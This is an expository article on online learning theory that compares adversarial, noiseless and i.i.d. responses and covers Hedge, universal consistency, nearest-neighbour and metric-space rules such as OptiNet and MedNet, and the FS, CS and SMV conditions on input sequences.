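# Learning from adversarial, noiseless and i.i.d. responses: what can be guaranteed in each case

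## The prediction problem and the three kinds of response

In online learning, an algorithm, called the learner, receives an input, predicts the response, and then sees the true response before receiving the next input. Classical statistical learning theory separates training from testing and assumes that the data for both come from the same distribution. Online learning combines the two and can work under weaker assumptions. The responses may come from a fixed distribution, an unknown rule, or an adversary who wants the learner to fail. The guarantees an algorithm can give differ sharply between these cases, and they also depend on whether the loss from a single error is bounded.

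### The protocol

A spam filter is an everyday instance. A message arrives, the filter marks it as spam or as genuine, the user confirms or corrects the mark, and the next message arrives. (Many real filters get corrections only for mail that reaches the inbox; the theory assumes that the truth comes out every time.) In general, round $t$ goes like this:

1. The learner sees an input $X_t$.
2. It predicts a value $\hat Y_t$, using the earlier inputs and responses, the new input and, if its designer wishes, random numbers of its own.
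3. It sees the response $Y_t$ and pays a loss $\ell(\hat Y_t, Y_t)$, which is zero for a perfect prediction and positive otherwise.

The input sequence, or input process, is $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, which may be random. A response that names a class, such as "spam", is a label. A learning rule consists of one function for each round, which turns the past data, the new input and a random draw into a prediction. In *Universal Regression with Adversarial Responses*, Blanchard and Jaillet (2022) require these functions to be measurable (regular enough for probability theory to handle) and the random draw in each round to be independent of the data.

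### Excess loss

Suppose the user labels each message by tossing a fair coin, and a filter's loss is 1 for a wrong mark and 0 for a right one (the 0-1 loss). Every filter then errs on half of the messages in the long run. If success required low loss, every filter would fail, simply because the labels are random. But any fixed rule for classifying messages also errs on half of them, so the filter does no worse than the rule. This is why *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses* (Hanneke, 2022) measures a learner by its excess loss over a fixed predictor.

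Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, derives the same measure from a guessing game. In each round, an opponent draws a number between 0 and 1 from a fixed distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and a player guesses the number and is scored by the squared error. A player who knew the distribution would guess its mean, which gives the lowest possible average error, $\sigma^2$ per round. A fair score therefore subtracts $\sigma^2$ per round from the player's total. Orabona then drops the assumption of a fixed distribution and instead subtracts the total squared error of the best single guess in hindsight.

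With inputs, the standard of comparison is a fixed function $f^*$ from inputs to values. The long-run average excess loss of a learning rule $f$ against $f^*$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(f, f^*) = \limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\ell(\hat Y_t, Y_t) - \ell(f^*(X_t), Y_t)\Big).$$

The limit superior (limsup) is the highest level to which the averages keep returning. The definition requires it because the averages may oscillate forever on badly behaved data. The excess can be negative because a learner that adapts may beat a fixed function. The sum without the factor $1/T$ is called regret, and a long-run average excess of at most zero means that regret grows more slowly than $T$.

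### Where the responses come from

I.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) responses are the classical case, in which the pairs $(X_t, Y_t)$ are drawn independently from one fixed, unknown distribution. The labels may be noisy, so the same message can get different labels on different days. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the weather as an example of an i.i.d. environment, because it is uncertain but not adversarial. The example is loose, because rain on one day makes rain on the next more likely.

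Noiseless responses satisfy $Y_t = f^*(X_t)$ for one fixed, unknown measurable function $f^*$. Such responses are often called "realizable". The inputs no longer have to be i.i.d. Since $f^*$ has zero loss, the learner's excess loss against it equals the learner's loss, so success in this case means that the average loss tends to zero. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) studies this setting.

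Arbitrary responses obey no law, so $Y_t$ may depend in any way on the inputs and the other responses, but not on the learner's random draws. Adversarial responses may also depend on the learner's draws from earlier rounds. In neither case may $Y_t$ depend on the current round's draw. Seldin's textbook calls the first kind an oblivious adversary and the second an adaptive adversary. The two notions coincide for a rule that uses no randomness.

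An adversary in this sense controls only the responses, while the distribution of the input sequence stays the same. Seldin gives spam filtering as an example of an adversarial environment, where spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter. Strictly speaking, this is a different problem, because the spammers choose the inputs.

I.i.d. and noiseless responses are both special cases of arbitrary responses, so a guarantee for arbitrary responses covers them too. Neither special case contains the other. The coin-tossing user's responses are i.i.d. but as noisy as possible. A user who applies one strict rule to mail that changes character every week gives noiseless responses that are far from i.i.d.

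### Why the learner has to randomise

If a filter makes no random choices, anyone who knows its rule can predict its next mark and supply the opposite label, so that the filter errs in all $T$ rounds. Exactly one of the two constant functions, "always spam" and "always genuine", errs in each round, so the better of them errs at most $T/2$ times. The filter's error rate therefore exceeds that of the better constant by at least one half, however large $T$ is. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls this Cover's impossibility result. Because the filter's rule is deterministic, the opponent can compute all the labels before the game starts, so arbitrary responses are enough to defeat the filter even if they don't react to its marks.

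The solution is to have the filter predict "spam" with some probability $p_t$. The opponent may know $p_t$ but must choose the label before the draw. Predicting by a fair coin toss limits the expected errors to $T/2$ against any opponent. According to *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023), randomised learners are "just" a factor of 1/2 better than deterministic ones, so a randomised error rate of 25% corresponds to a deterministic one of 50%. One direction of this comparison follows from replacing each $p_t$ with the nearer label. The resulting deterministic filter errs only where the randomised one had at least an even chance of erring, so it makes at most twice as many errors as the randomised filter makes in expectation. If the best constant prediction is wrong half the time, doubling the error rate from 50% to 100% raises the excess over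 that constant from zero to an average of half an error per round.

Randomisation is necessary here because no prediction lies between "spam" and "genuine". In the guessing game with squared error, by contrast, the player can hedge by guessing a number in the middle. Orabona proves that always guessing the average of the past numbers, without any randomness, gives a regret of at most $4 + 4\ln T$, or about 41 after 10,000 rounds, even if the opponent picks each number after seeing the guess.

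### Universal consistency

A learning rule is universally consistent under an input sequence if, for all responses of the allowed kind and each measurable function $f^*$, its long-run excess loss against $f^*$ is at most zero with probability one.

The order of "for each function" and "almost surely" in the definition matters. Suppose the inputs are independent uniform draws from the interval between 0 and 1, and the labels, 0 or 1, are fair coin tosses. With probability one, no input repeats, so once the labels are known, one can write down a function that equals 1 at exactly the inputs labeled 1. This function is measurable, because it differs from zero at only countably many points, and it makes no errors, while every learner errs half the time. If the definition required success against all functions at once, no rule could meet it even on these simple data. A function fixed before the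 labels are drawn, however, also errs half the time.

Even so, universal consistency is impossible for some input sequences. Let the inputs be 1, 2, 3, and so on, each appearing once, and let a separate fair coin toss determine each value $f^*(1), f^*(2), \ldots$ before the game starts. The responses are noiseless, but earlier values carry no information about the next one, so every rule errs half the time. Therefore, for each rule there is at least one function $f^*$ for which it is not consistent.

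Theorists get around this difficulty in two main ways. The first leaves the inputs and responses unrestricted and asks the learner to compete only with the functions in some limited class, such as linear classifiers. In the noiseless case with two labels, the Littlestone dimension of the class, which measures its richness, determines whether a learner can keep its number of mistakes finite. The second allows every measurable function but restricts the inputs. The i.i.d. theory that began with Stone's theorem of 1977 takes this second approach, although it also restricts the responses. Hanneke (2022) also points to a roughly opposite approach, in which Kulkarni, Posner and Sandilya (2002) left the inputs unrestricted but required the responses to scatter independently around a continuous function.

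Under the second approach, we ask which input sequences are learnable. A sequence is learnable if some learning rule is universally consistent under it, even if the rule is designed for that sequence alone. Which sequences are learnable depends on the loss and the kind of response. The conditions known to separate learnable sequences from the rest are called finite support (FS), continuous submeasure (CS) and sublinear measurable visits (SMV).

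In practice, the designer of a learning rule has no description of the input sequence. An optimistically universal rule is universally consistent under every learnable input sequence. If such a rule is not universally consistent under a given input sequence, no rule is. The term comes from Hanneke (2017), who derives it from an "optimist's decision theory", in which anyone who tries to learn has already assumed that learning is possible, and the best strategies assume nothing more.

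It is not obvious that such a rule exists, since Hanneke proves that none does in the inductive setting, where the learner stops updating after a first batch of examples. He also shows that no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether an input process is learnable. Learnability must therefore be assumed, which makes a rule that works whenever the assumption is true more useful.

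### Kinds of loss

The theorems on learnability depend on a few properties of the loss and of the value space, which is the set of possible responses.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded loss | No loss exceeds some finite number | 0-1 loss on labels |
| Unbounded loss | Losses can be as large as one likes | Absolute error on the whole real line |
| Metric loss | The loss is a distance: symmetric, zero only between equal values, and no greater directly than by way of a third value (the triangle inequality) | Absolute error; 0-1 loss |
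| Power loss | The loss is a distance raised to a power above 1 | Squared error |
| Near-metric loss | As for a metric loss, except that the triangle inequality may need a constant factor $c$ | Squared error, with $c = 2$ |
| Totally bounded value space | For every tolerance, some finite set of values comes within that tolerance of all values | Numbers from 0 to 1 with absolute error |

Squared error is a power loss but not a distance, because it can violate the triangle inequality. The squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, while the errors between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 are 1 each, so they sum to only 2. Doubling the sum restores the inequality, here with equality.

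Total boundedness is stronger than boundedness. For a tolerance of 0.1, every number from 0 to 1 is close enough to one of the ten numbers 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An infinite set of labels with the 0-1 loss is bounded but not totally bounded, because any two different labels are at distance 1, so no finite subset comes close to all the others. The loss for a real spam filter may fit none of the distance-like categories, because losing a genuine message is usually worse than letting spam through, which makes the loss asymmetric. Hanneke (2017) notes that most of his theory for metric losses extends to such losses.

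### Hedge

The standard tool against adversarial responses is Hedge, a randomised rule that chooses among $N$ experts. An expert is anything that issues a prediction in every round, such as one fixed function of the input. The method goes back to Vovk (1990) and to Littlestone and Warmuth (1994). Let $L$ be the largest possible loss, let $C_t(i)$ be the total loss of expert $i$ over the first $t$ rounds, and fix a learning rate $\eta > 0$. In round $t$, Hedge does the following:

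1. It gives expert $i$ the weight $e^{-\eta C_{t-1}(i)}$, so that all experts start level and each unit of loss shrinks an expert's weight by the same factor.
2. It divides the weights by their sum, which turns them into probabilities.
3. It draws one expert with these probabilities and copies that expert's prediction.
4. It sees the response, works out what every expert lost, and updates the totals.

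The analysis follows the sum of the weights, $W_t = \sum_i e^{-\eta C_t(i)}$, which starts at $W_0 = N$. Write $h_t$ for Hedge's expected loss in round $t$, given the past. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives $W_t / W_{t-1} \le e^{-\eta h_t + \eta^2 L^2/8}$, so the sum of the weights falls quickly whenever Hedge expects to lose much. It cannot fall below the weight of the best expert, $e^{-\eta C^*}$, where $C^*$ is the smallest total loss after $T$ rounds. Multiplying the inequalities for all rounds, taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ yields

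$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t - C^* \ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta\, T L^2}{8}.$$

*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this bound from the 2006 textbook of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. A small $\eta$ makes Hedge slow to abandon bad experts, and a large one makes it overreact to recent losses. The best compromise, $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}\,/L$, gives an expected regret of at most

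$$L\,\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

With 100 experts, 10,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, Hedge's expected total loss is at most about 152 more than the best expert's, or 0.015 a round. The learning rate is about 0.06, so an expert whose total loss is 100 more than the leader's has roughly 1/400 of the leader's weight. The bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm, so having a million experts instead of a hundred would raise it from 152 to about 263. For a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$ rather than on average, Hanneke (2022) quotes a version with the extra term $\sqrt{T \ln(1/\delta)/2}$ for losses of at most 1. At 99% confidence, this term adds about another 152.

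Hedge's bound leaves little room for improvement. If the losses of all experts are fair coin tosses, every learner has an expected loss of $T/2$, while the luckiest of the $N$ experts loses less. Seldin reports that this gap approaches $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$ as $N$ and $T$ grow, which matches Hedge's bound, including the constant. For the case where $T$ is not known in advance, he uses a learning rate that shrinks as the game goes on, which raises the bound by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, to about 215 in the example.

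The follow the leader strategy copies whichever expert has the smallest total loss so far. With i.i.d. losses, its expected excess loss over the expert with the lowest mean loss stays below a constant however long it runs. But it is deterministic once its tie-breaking rule is fixed, so an adversary can make it fail by Cover's argument.

Hedge's bound holds after any number of rounds, whereas universal consistency concerns only the limit and gives no bound on the loss after, say, 10,000 rounds. But Hedge's bound covers only a finite list of experts, and there are usually uncountably many measurable functions. Rules that compete with all of them use Hedge as a component and also need a way to choose the experts. The factor $L$ is harder to deal with. If the loss is unbounded, there is no finite $L$, and a single enormous response can add more loss than all the earlier rounds together.

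## I.i.d. responses: consistency for every distribution

When the pairs $(X_t, Y_t)$ are i.i.d., the risk of a function $f$ is its expected loss on a fresh pair, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X), Y)$. The Bayes risk $R^*$ is the infimum of the risks of all measurable functions. By the strong law of large numbers, the average loss of a fixed function converges to its risk. Blanchard and Jaillet point out that, if the distribution has a finite first moment, consistency therefore amounts to reaching $R^*$. A universally consistent learner does this for every such distribution.

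Under the 0-1 loss, the best function predicts the most likely label for each input. Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean response given the input, and under absolute error it is a median.

Most of the theory concerns a batch version, in which the learner sees $n$ examples and then fixes a function $f_n$. A batch rule is weakly consistent if $R(f_n)$ converges to $R^*$ in expectation and strongly consistent if it converges with probability one. If the loss is bounded and the learner refits a strongly consistent batch rule after every round, its average online loss also tends to $R^*$. This is because its expected loss in each round, given the past, is the risk of its current function. These risks tend to $R^*$, and the average difference between actual and expected losses tends to zero.

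### Nearest neighbours and noise

The $k$-nearest-neighbour rule finds the $k$ earlier inputs closest to the new one and combines their responses, by majority vote for labels and by averaging for numbers. With $k = 1$ it copies the response of the closest input, which works poorly when responses are noisy. Suppose that every message is spam with probability 0.8, whatever its content. Copying one label gives an error rate of 32%, because the copied label and the true one differ with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$. A vote among three neighbours lowers the rate to about 26%, and a vote among 25 lowers it to 20.02%, almost the Bayes risk of 20%. For any fixed $k$, the error rate stays above the Bayes risk however many responses have been observed.

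A large $k$ has a cost of its own, because distant neighbours may follow a different pattern. Let the inputs be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the responses have variance $\sigma^2$ around a function whose slope is at most $C$. The $k$ nearest of $T$ inputs lie within a distance of about $k/T$, so the squared error of the average is at most roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \Big(\frac{Ck}{T}\Big)^2.$$

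The first term comes from noise and vanishes if $k$ grows without limit. The second comes from bias and vanishes if $k/T$ tends to zero. Setting $k = \sqrt T$ satisfies both conditions. For example, after 10,000 rounds the rule uses 100 neighbours, which is 1% of the data.

This calculation assumes a function with bounded slope, whereas universal consistency has to cover functions that jump everywhere. Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, closed the gap for inputs in $d$-dimensional Euclidean space. His theorem covers rules that predict with a weighted average of past responses, and for non-negative weights that sum to one it gives three conditions that are both necessary and sufficient:

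1. The total weight on inputs farther away than any fixed distance tends to zero.
2. The largest single weight tends to zero.
3. There is a constant $C$ such that, for every non-negative function $g$ with a finite mean, the weighted average of $g$ over the past inputs is in expectation at most $C$ times the mean of $g$.

The $k$-nearest-neighbour rule gives each neighbour the weight $1/k$, so the second condition requires $k \to \infty$, and the first follows from $k/T \to 0$. The third condition holds on a line with $C = 2$, because a point can be among the $k$ nearest neighbours of at most $2k$ other points, $k$ on each side. In $d$ dimensions it holds with a larger constant that depends only on $d$.

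The third condition allows the theorem to hold without assuming smoothness. Any measurable function with a finite mean can be approximated by a continuous function, with an average difference as small as desired. The continuous function takes nearly equal values at nearby inputs, which controls the bias. The third condition keeps the average difference between the two functions small at the neighbours too, so a few badly placed inputs cannot magnify it.

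Stone proved that the risk converges in expectation. Devroye, Gyorfi and colleagues (1994) proved almost sure convergence in *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates*, with the added requirement that $k/\log n$ tend to infinity, which $k = \sqrt n$ also meets.

### From Euclidean space to metric spaces

Inputs are often curves, shapes or strings of text, for which we have only the distance between any two of them. In such spaces, the geometric property behind Stone's third condition can fail. For example, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, the points one unit along each axis are $\sqrt 2$ apart from each other but at distance 1 from the origin, so the origin is the nearest neighbour of all of them.

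*Universal Bayes consistency in metric spaces* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2019) discusses distributions on infinite-dimensional spaces for which the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule provably fails. For these distributions, as a ball around an input shrinks, the average probability of a label over the ball need not approach the probability at the input. Averaging over neighbours then gives the wrong answer however close they are, even if the labels contain no noise.

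Three newer rules avoid the problem by dividing the space into cells and making one prediction per cell.

| Rule | Centres of the cells | Prediction in a cell | Responses and losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptiNet | Sample inputs at a minimum spacing | Most frequent label | Countably many labels, 0-1 loss |
| Proto-NN | A separate random sample of inputs | Most frequent label, or the average | Finitely many labels with 0-1 loss; real numbers with a finite mean |
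| MedNet | As for OptiNet | Value with the smallest total loss | Separable value spaces with a metric loss of finite mean; countable value spaces with any bounded loss |

OptiNet, the rule of Hanneke and colleagues, works as follows:

1. It picks a spacing $\gamma$ from the distances between sample inputs.
2. It selects sample inputs at least $\gamma$ apart until it can add no more. These form a net.
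3. It assigns every point of the space to the closest net point, which creates the cells, and labels each cell by majority vote.
4. It repeats this for every candidate spacing and keeps the one with the lowest upper bound on the risk.

The bound is the error on the sample plus a penalty. Two examples per cell are enough to rebuild the classifier, one to mark the centre and one to supply the label. If $m$ of the $n$ examples determine the classifier, the other $n - m$ serve as a test set, and the penalty is at most of order $\sqrt{(m/n)\ln(n/m)}$, which tends to zero if $m/n$ does.

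For a fixed spacing, $m/n$ does tend to zero whenever the space is separable, meaning that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, as the fractions do on the real line. One can cut such a space into countably many pieces narrower than $\gamma$, each of which holds at most one net point. For any $\varepsilon$, finitely many pieces, say $K$, carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability, so the net has at most about $K + \varepsilon n$ points. (The SMV condition asks for the same slow growth in visited cells when the inputs are not i.i.d.)

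OptiNet needs slightly less than separability. A space is essentially separable if every probability distribution on it puts all its mass on a separable subset. Hanneke and colleagues proved that OptiNet is strongly universally consistent in every such space, and that no rule is even weakly universally consistent in any other space.

Part of the impossibility proof is a counting argument. Once the inputs are given, a deterministic learner can produce only countably many classifiers, one for each finite string of labels. In one of the proof's two cases, a space that is not essentially separable has a family of classifiers, any two of which disagree with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The family is so large that a random choice from it avoids any given countable subset with probability one. Each classifier the learner can produce is within $\varepsilon/2$ of at most one member of the family,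 so the learner almost surely has error at least $\varepsilon/2$ on a randomly chosen target.

This limit hardly matters in practice. Most set theorists believe that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor rule out the existence of a metric space that is not essentially separable. OptiNet succeeds in every metric space where any rule does. This kind of optimism concerns the choice of space, whereas the optimistically universal rules defined earlier must succeed on every learnable input sequence within a given space.

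*Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms in metric spaces* (Györfi and Weiss, 2020) showed that a much simpler algorithm, Proto-NN, is enough for universal consistency. It uses $m$ extra inputs without responses as the centres of its cells, and requires only that $m$ grow without limit while $m/n$ tends to zero. It has no spacing to tune, although a practical user would still choose $m$ from the data.

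The proof again separates bias from noise. The distance from a new input to the closest centre tends to zero, which removes the bias by way of a smooth approximation. For the noise, Györfi and Weiss add up the deviations of the cell totals from their expected values. With responses between $-L$ and $L$, the sum exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most

$$(2^m + 1)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/(18L^2)},$$

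where $2^m$ counts the ways to combine cells. The exponential wins in the end because $m$ is much smaller than $n$. At moderate sizes the bound is weak: with $n = 10{,}000$, $m = 100$ and $L = 1$, it is vacuous for any $\varepsilon$ below about 0.35.

### Values that never occur in the data

OptiNet predicts only labels it has seen, which is harmless under the 0-1 loss but not under other metric losses. Blanchard and Jaillet give an example with three equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The response is equally likely to be any of the three, and the inputs carry no information about it. The loss is the ordinary distance in the plane.

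Any two of the points are $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.732$ apart. A rule that repeats an observed value is right a third of the time and otherwise has a loss of $\sqrt 3$, so its average loss is $\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt 3 \approx 1.155$. Predicting the centre of the circle gives a loss of exactly 1 in every round, although the centre never occurs as a response. The first rule's average loss stays about 0.155 higher than this, however much data it sees.

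Under a metric loss, repeating an observed response to predict an independent new one gives at most twice the expected loss of the best fixed value, by the triangle inequality. The ratio approaches two as $N$ grows in a star-shaped space, where $N$ equally likely responses are at distance 1 from each other and 1/2 from a central value. Repeating a response there has expected loss $1 - 1/N$, while predicting the centre has expected loss 1/2. *Metric-valued regression* (Cohen and Kontorovich, 2022) uses the case $N = 3$, where the expected losses are 2/3 and 1/2, to show that majority-vote rules such as OptiNet are inconsistent for general metric losses.

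Averaging the coordinates would find the centre of the circle, but a general metric space has no addition, so it has no averages. Cohen and Kontorovich's own rule, MedNet, instead gives each cell the value with the smallest total loss to the responses in it. The candidates can include values that were not observed, and since the value space may be infinite, MedNet searches a finite list that grows with the sample. The list must grow slowly because the compression argument now includes the bits needed to name each cell's value. For countable value spaces with a bounded loss, the consistency proof does not require the loss to be a metric, so it also covers asymmetric losses such as the spam filter's.

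### Unbounded responses

If responses can be arbitrarily large, a single one can ruin the average in its cell. For i.i.d. responses, a finite first moment is enough to prevent lasting damage. Split the responses at a cut-off $M$. By the strong law of large numbers, the large ones contribute

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n |Y_i|\,\mathbf 1\{|Y_i| > M\} \ \longrightarrow\ \mathbb{E}\big[|Y|\,\mathbf 1\{|Y| > M\}\big],$$

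and if $\mathbb{E}|Y|$ is finite, the right-hand side tends to zero as $M$ grows. Suppose, for example, that $|Y|$ exceeds $y$ with probability $1/y^2$ for all $y \ge 1$. Responses above $M$ then contribute $2/M$ to the average, or 0.01 for a cut-off of 200. If the probability is $1/y$ instead, the contribution is infinite for every cut-off.

The rule must also keep any one example from influencing too many predictions. Otherwise, a single extreme response could distort the prediction for every later input in its cell. Györfi and Weiss therefore modify Proto-NN to predict 0 in any cell with fewer than $\log n$ examples, and require $m \log n / n$ to tend to zero. In the long run, the large responses then shift predictions on new inputs by an average of at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times their contribution to the sample average. The rest of the data is bounded, so the earlier proof applies to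 it.

In this theorem, the average distance between Proto-NN's prediction and the mean response given the input converges to zero. Consistency under squared error needs a finite $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$, which is a first-moment condition on the loss rather than on the response. MedNet likewise requires the expected loss $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(y_0, Y)$ to be finite for some value $y_0$, and by the triangle inequality it is then finite for every value. If a response is farther from $y_0$ than a cut-off, MedNet replaces it with the closest value within the cut-off, which it raises as the sample grows.

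These theorems concern batch risk. When losses are unbounded, the risk can converge while the online average does not, because rare, very large errors can keep the average high. Blanchard and Jaillet cover the online case using empirical integrability, which for i.i.d. responses is equivalent to a finite first moment.

A finite first moment is sufficient but not always necessary. Cohen and Kontorovich take inputs from the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean, and set $Y = X$. Every constant has infinite expected loss, but $f(x) = x$ has zero risk, and linear regression finds it from two distinct examples. They ask for a necessary and sufficient condition, and suggest a finite $R^*$ as an optimistic candidate.

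No single rule succeeds under every distribution with finite $R^*$. Let the input be the positive integer $i$ with probability $2^{-i}$, and let a separate fair coin toss for each $i$, made before the first round, fix its response as $4^i$ or $-4^i$. The responses are noiseless, so $R^* = 0$. After any number of rounds, infinitely many integers remain unseen. On each of them the learner has at least an even chance of losing $4^i$ or more, a loss that adds at least $2^{-i} \times 4^i = 2^i$ to its risk. The risk is therefore infinite with probability one.

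### No common rate

Even for i.i.d. pairs, no universally consistent rule converges at a rate that holds for every distribution. Györfi and Weiss recall the slow-rate theorem from the 1996 textbook of Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, by which the excess risk of any classification rule can shrink arbitrarily slowly. More precisely, for any rule and any decreasing sequence $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ that tends to zero with $a_1 \le 1/16$, there is a distribution with $R^* = 0$ under which the expected risk after $n$ examples is at least $a_n$ for every $n$.

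The proof uses inputs that are positive integers with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ and labels fixed by fair coin tosses before the start. A rule can do no better than guess on integers it has not seen, so its expected risk, averaged over the coin tosses, is at least

$$\frac12 \sum_{i} p_i (1 - p_i)^n.$$

This is half the probability that the next input is new. Spreading the probabilities over enough rare integers makes it fall as slowly as desired. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average, and refining the argument gives a single labelling that is bad enough for all $n$ at once.

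For example, if $p_i$ is proportional to $1/(i \ln^2 i)$ for $i \ge 2$, the chance that the next input is new falls roughly like $1/\ln n$. Halving the error then requires squaring the number of examples, say from ten thousand to a hundred million. The labels contain no noise, so the error falls slowly only because the function can be arbitrary.

Assumptions about the distribution make it possible to guarantee a rate. Suppose there are two labels, the inputs stay within a bounded region of $d$-dimensional space, and the probability of each label changes with the input at a bounded rate. With $k$ of order $n^{2/(2+d)}$, the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule then has an expected excess risk of order $n^{-1/(2+d)}$. Reducing this bound tenfold takes a thousand times as many examples in one dimension and a trillion times as many in ten. The rates improve if inputs whose two labels are almost equally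 likely are rare. A single rate also holds for every distribution of i.i.d. inputs if the learner is compared only with classifiers from a class whose VC dimension, a measure of its richness, is finite.

*Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2014) derives distribution-dependent finite-sample bounds for metric spaces. The original papers on OptiNet and Proto-NN do not establish convergence rates. Györfi and Weiss obtained the nearest-neighbour rates for a hybrid that stores at each centre the majority label among that centre's $k$ nearest neighbours, but the hybrid is inconsistent in some infinite-dimensional spaces where Proto-NN is consistent.

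## Three conditions on the input sequence

The theorems for i.i.d. responses assume that all inputs come from one distribution. Without this assumption, learnability depends on how often the input sequence enters new parts of the input space. Three conditions limit this: finite support (FS), continuous submeasure (CS) and sublinear measurable visits (SMV), in order from strictest to weakest. For bounded losses and noiseless responses, a sequence is learnable exactly when it satisfies SMV. If the responses are adversarial, the exact condition is SMV in some cases and CS in others. For unbounded losses and unrestricted responses, a sequence must satisfy FS to be learnable.

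### Definitions

The upper frequency of a measurable set $A$ of inputs is the long-run share of rounds that the sequence spends in $A$, with a limit superior in case the share never settles:

$$\hat\mu(A) = \limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\,\big|\{t \le T : X_t \in A\}\big|.$$

The three conditions are:

1. FS: the sequence almost surely contains finitely many distinct points, so $|\{X_1, X_2, \ldots\}| < \infty$.
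2. CS: $\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu(A_k)] \to 0$ for all measurable sets $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \cdots$ that have no point in common.
3. SMV: for every partition of the input space into countably many measurable cells, the number of cells that $X_1, \ldots, X_T$ visit is almost surely $o(T)$, which means that its ratio to $T$ tends to zero.

FS allows only finitely many distinct points, although their number may be random and have no fixed upper limit. CS allows infinitely many, but does not allow a lasting share of the sequence to fall in ever smaller sets, such as the integers from $k$ upwards as $k$ grows. SMV allows that too, and rules out only sequences that keep entering new cells at a steady rate.

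The name "continuous submeasure" describes the function that assigns $\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu(A)]$ to each set $A$. It is a submeasure because it is zero for the empty set, never decreases when a set grows, and for a union is at most the sum over the parts. CS also requires it to be continuous. The function need not be a measure, because the upper frequencies of disjoint sets can sum to more than one. In Hanneke's example, a sequence alternates between two points in blocks, switching at rounds 3, 9, 27 and so on. At the end of each late block, the current point accounts for about three quarters of all rounds so far, so both points have an upper frequency of 3/4.

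Hanneke also gives equivalent forms of CS and SMV that show how the conditions differ for a learner. Under CS, for any countable partition, the upper frequency of the cells not visited by round $n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. Under SMV, for any countable partition, the share of rounds in which the input enters its cell for the first time tends to zero. A learner that receives no responses after round $n$ has no information about cells first visited later, so it needs CS. Hanneke proves that CS is also sufficient for such a learner when responses are noiseless and losses are bounded. An online learner receives a response at the first visit to each cell, so only first visits have to be rare.

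SMV also has a weaker version, which requires only that the expected number of visited cells be $o(T)$. Hanneke lists both versions in *Open Problem* (2021). A sequence can satisfy the weaker version but not the almost-sure one. For example, independently for each $k \ge 1$, rounds $2^k$ to $2^{k+1}-1$ could all bring new integers with probability $1/k$ and otherwise repeat a single point. The expected number of distinct points is of order $T/\ln T$. But because the sum of $1/k$ diverges, there are almost surely infinitely many blocks of new integers, and at the end of each one, more than half of all rounds so far have brought a new point. A learner's average loss would therefore rise repeatedly, so consistency with probability one needs the almost-sure version.

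FS can also be stated in terms of partitions. Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke (2022), in *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses*, proved that a sequence satisfies FS exactly when, for every countable measurable partition, it almost surely visits only finitely many cells. FS immediately implies the partition condition. The converse had been an open problem, because the partition must be fixed before the random inputs appear, so one can't simply put each input in its own cell. The proof overcomes this by constructing partitions at random.

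### Why each condition implies the next

Suppose that a sequence satisfies FS, and let $A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \cdots$ have no point in common. The sequence visits only finitely many points, and each of them lies outside $A_k$ once $k is large enough. Some $A_k$ therefore contains none of them, and $\hat\mu(A_k) = 0$ from then on. Upper frequencies never exceed one, so their expectations also tend to zero, and the sequence satisfies CS.

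Now suppose that a sequence satisfies CS, and take a partition into cells $A_1, A_2, \ldots$. Let $B_m$ be the union of all cells after the $m$-th. By round $T$, the sequence has visited at most $m$ of the first $m$ cells, and each further visited cell has used up at least one round in $B_m$. Therefore

$$\frac{\text{number of visited cells}}{T} \ \le\ \frac{m}{T} + \frac{\text{number of rounds in } B_m}{T}.$$

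As $T$ grows, the first term vanishes and the limit superior of the second is $\hat\mu(B_m)$. The sets $B_m$ shrink to the empty set, so $\hat\mu(B_m)$ almost surely tends to zero as $m$ grows, and SMV follows.

### Four test sequences

Four simple sequences separate the conditions.

| Name | Inputs | Distinct points in 10,000 rounds | FS | CS | SMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant sequence | $X_t = 0$ | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
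| Uniform sequence | Independent uniform draws from $[0,1]$ | 10,000 | no | yes | yes |
| Doubling sequence | $X_t = \lfloor \log_2 t \rfloor$ | 14 | no | no | yes |
| Counting sequence | $X_t = t$ | 10,000 | no | no | no |

The constant sequence visits one point, so it satisfies FS and therefore the other two conditions.

The uniform sequence almost surely never repeats a point, so it violates FS. By the strong law of large numbers, the upper frequency of a set equals its length (Lebesgue measure), and the lengths of sets that shrink to the empty set tend to zero, so CS holds. SMV follows, even though every round brings a new point, because the numbers in $[0,1]$ cannot each have their own cell in a countable partition. For example, if the cells are the intervals from $1/(k+1)$ to $1/k$, the expected number of visited cells after $T$ rounds is about $\sqrt{\pi T}$, or 177 when $T = 10{,}000$.

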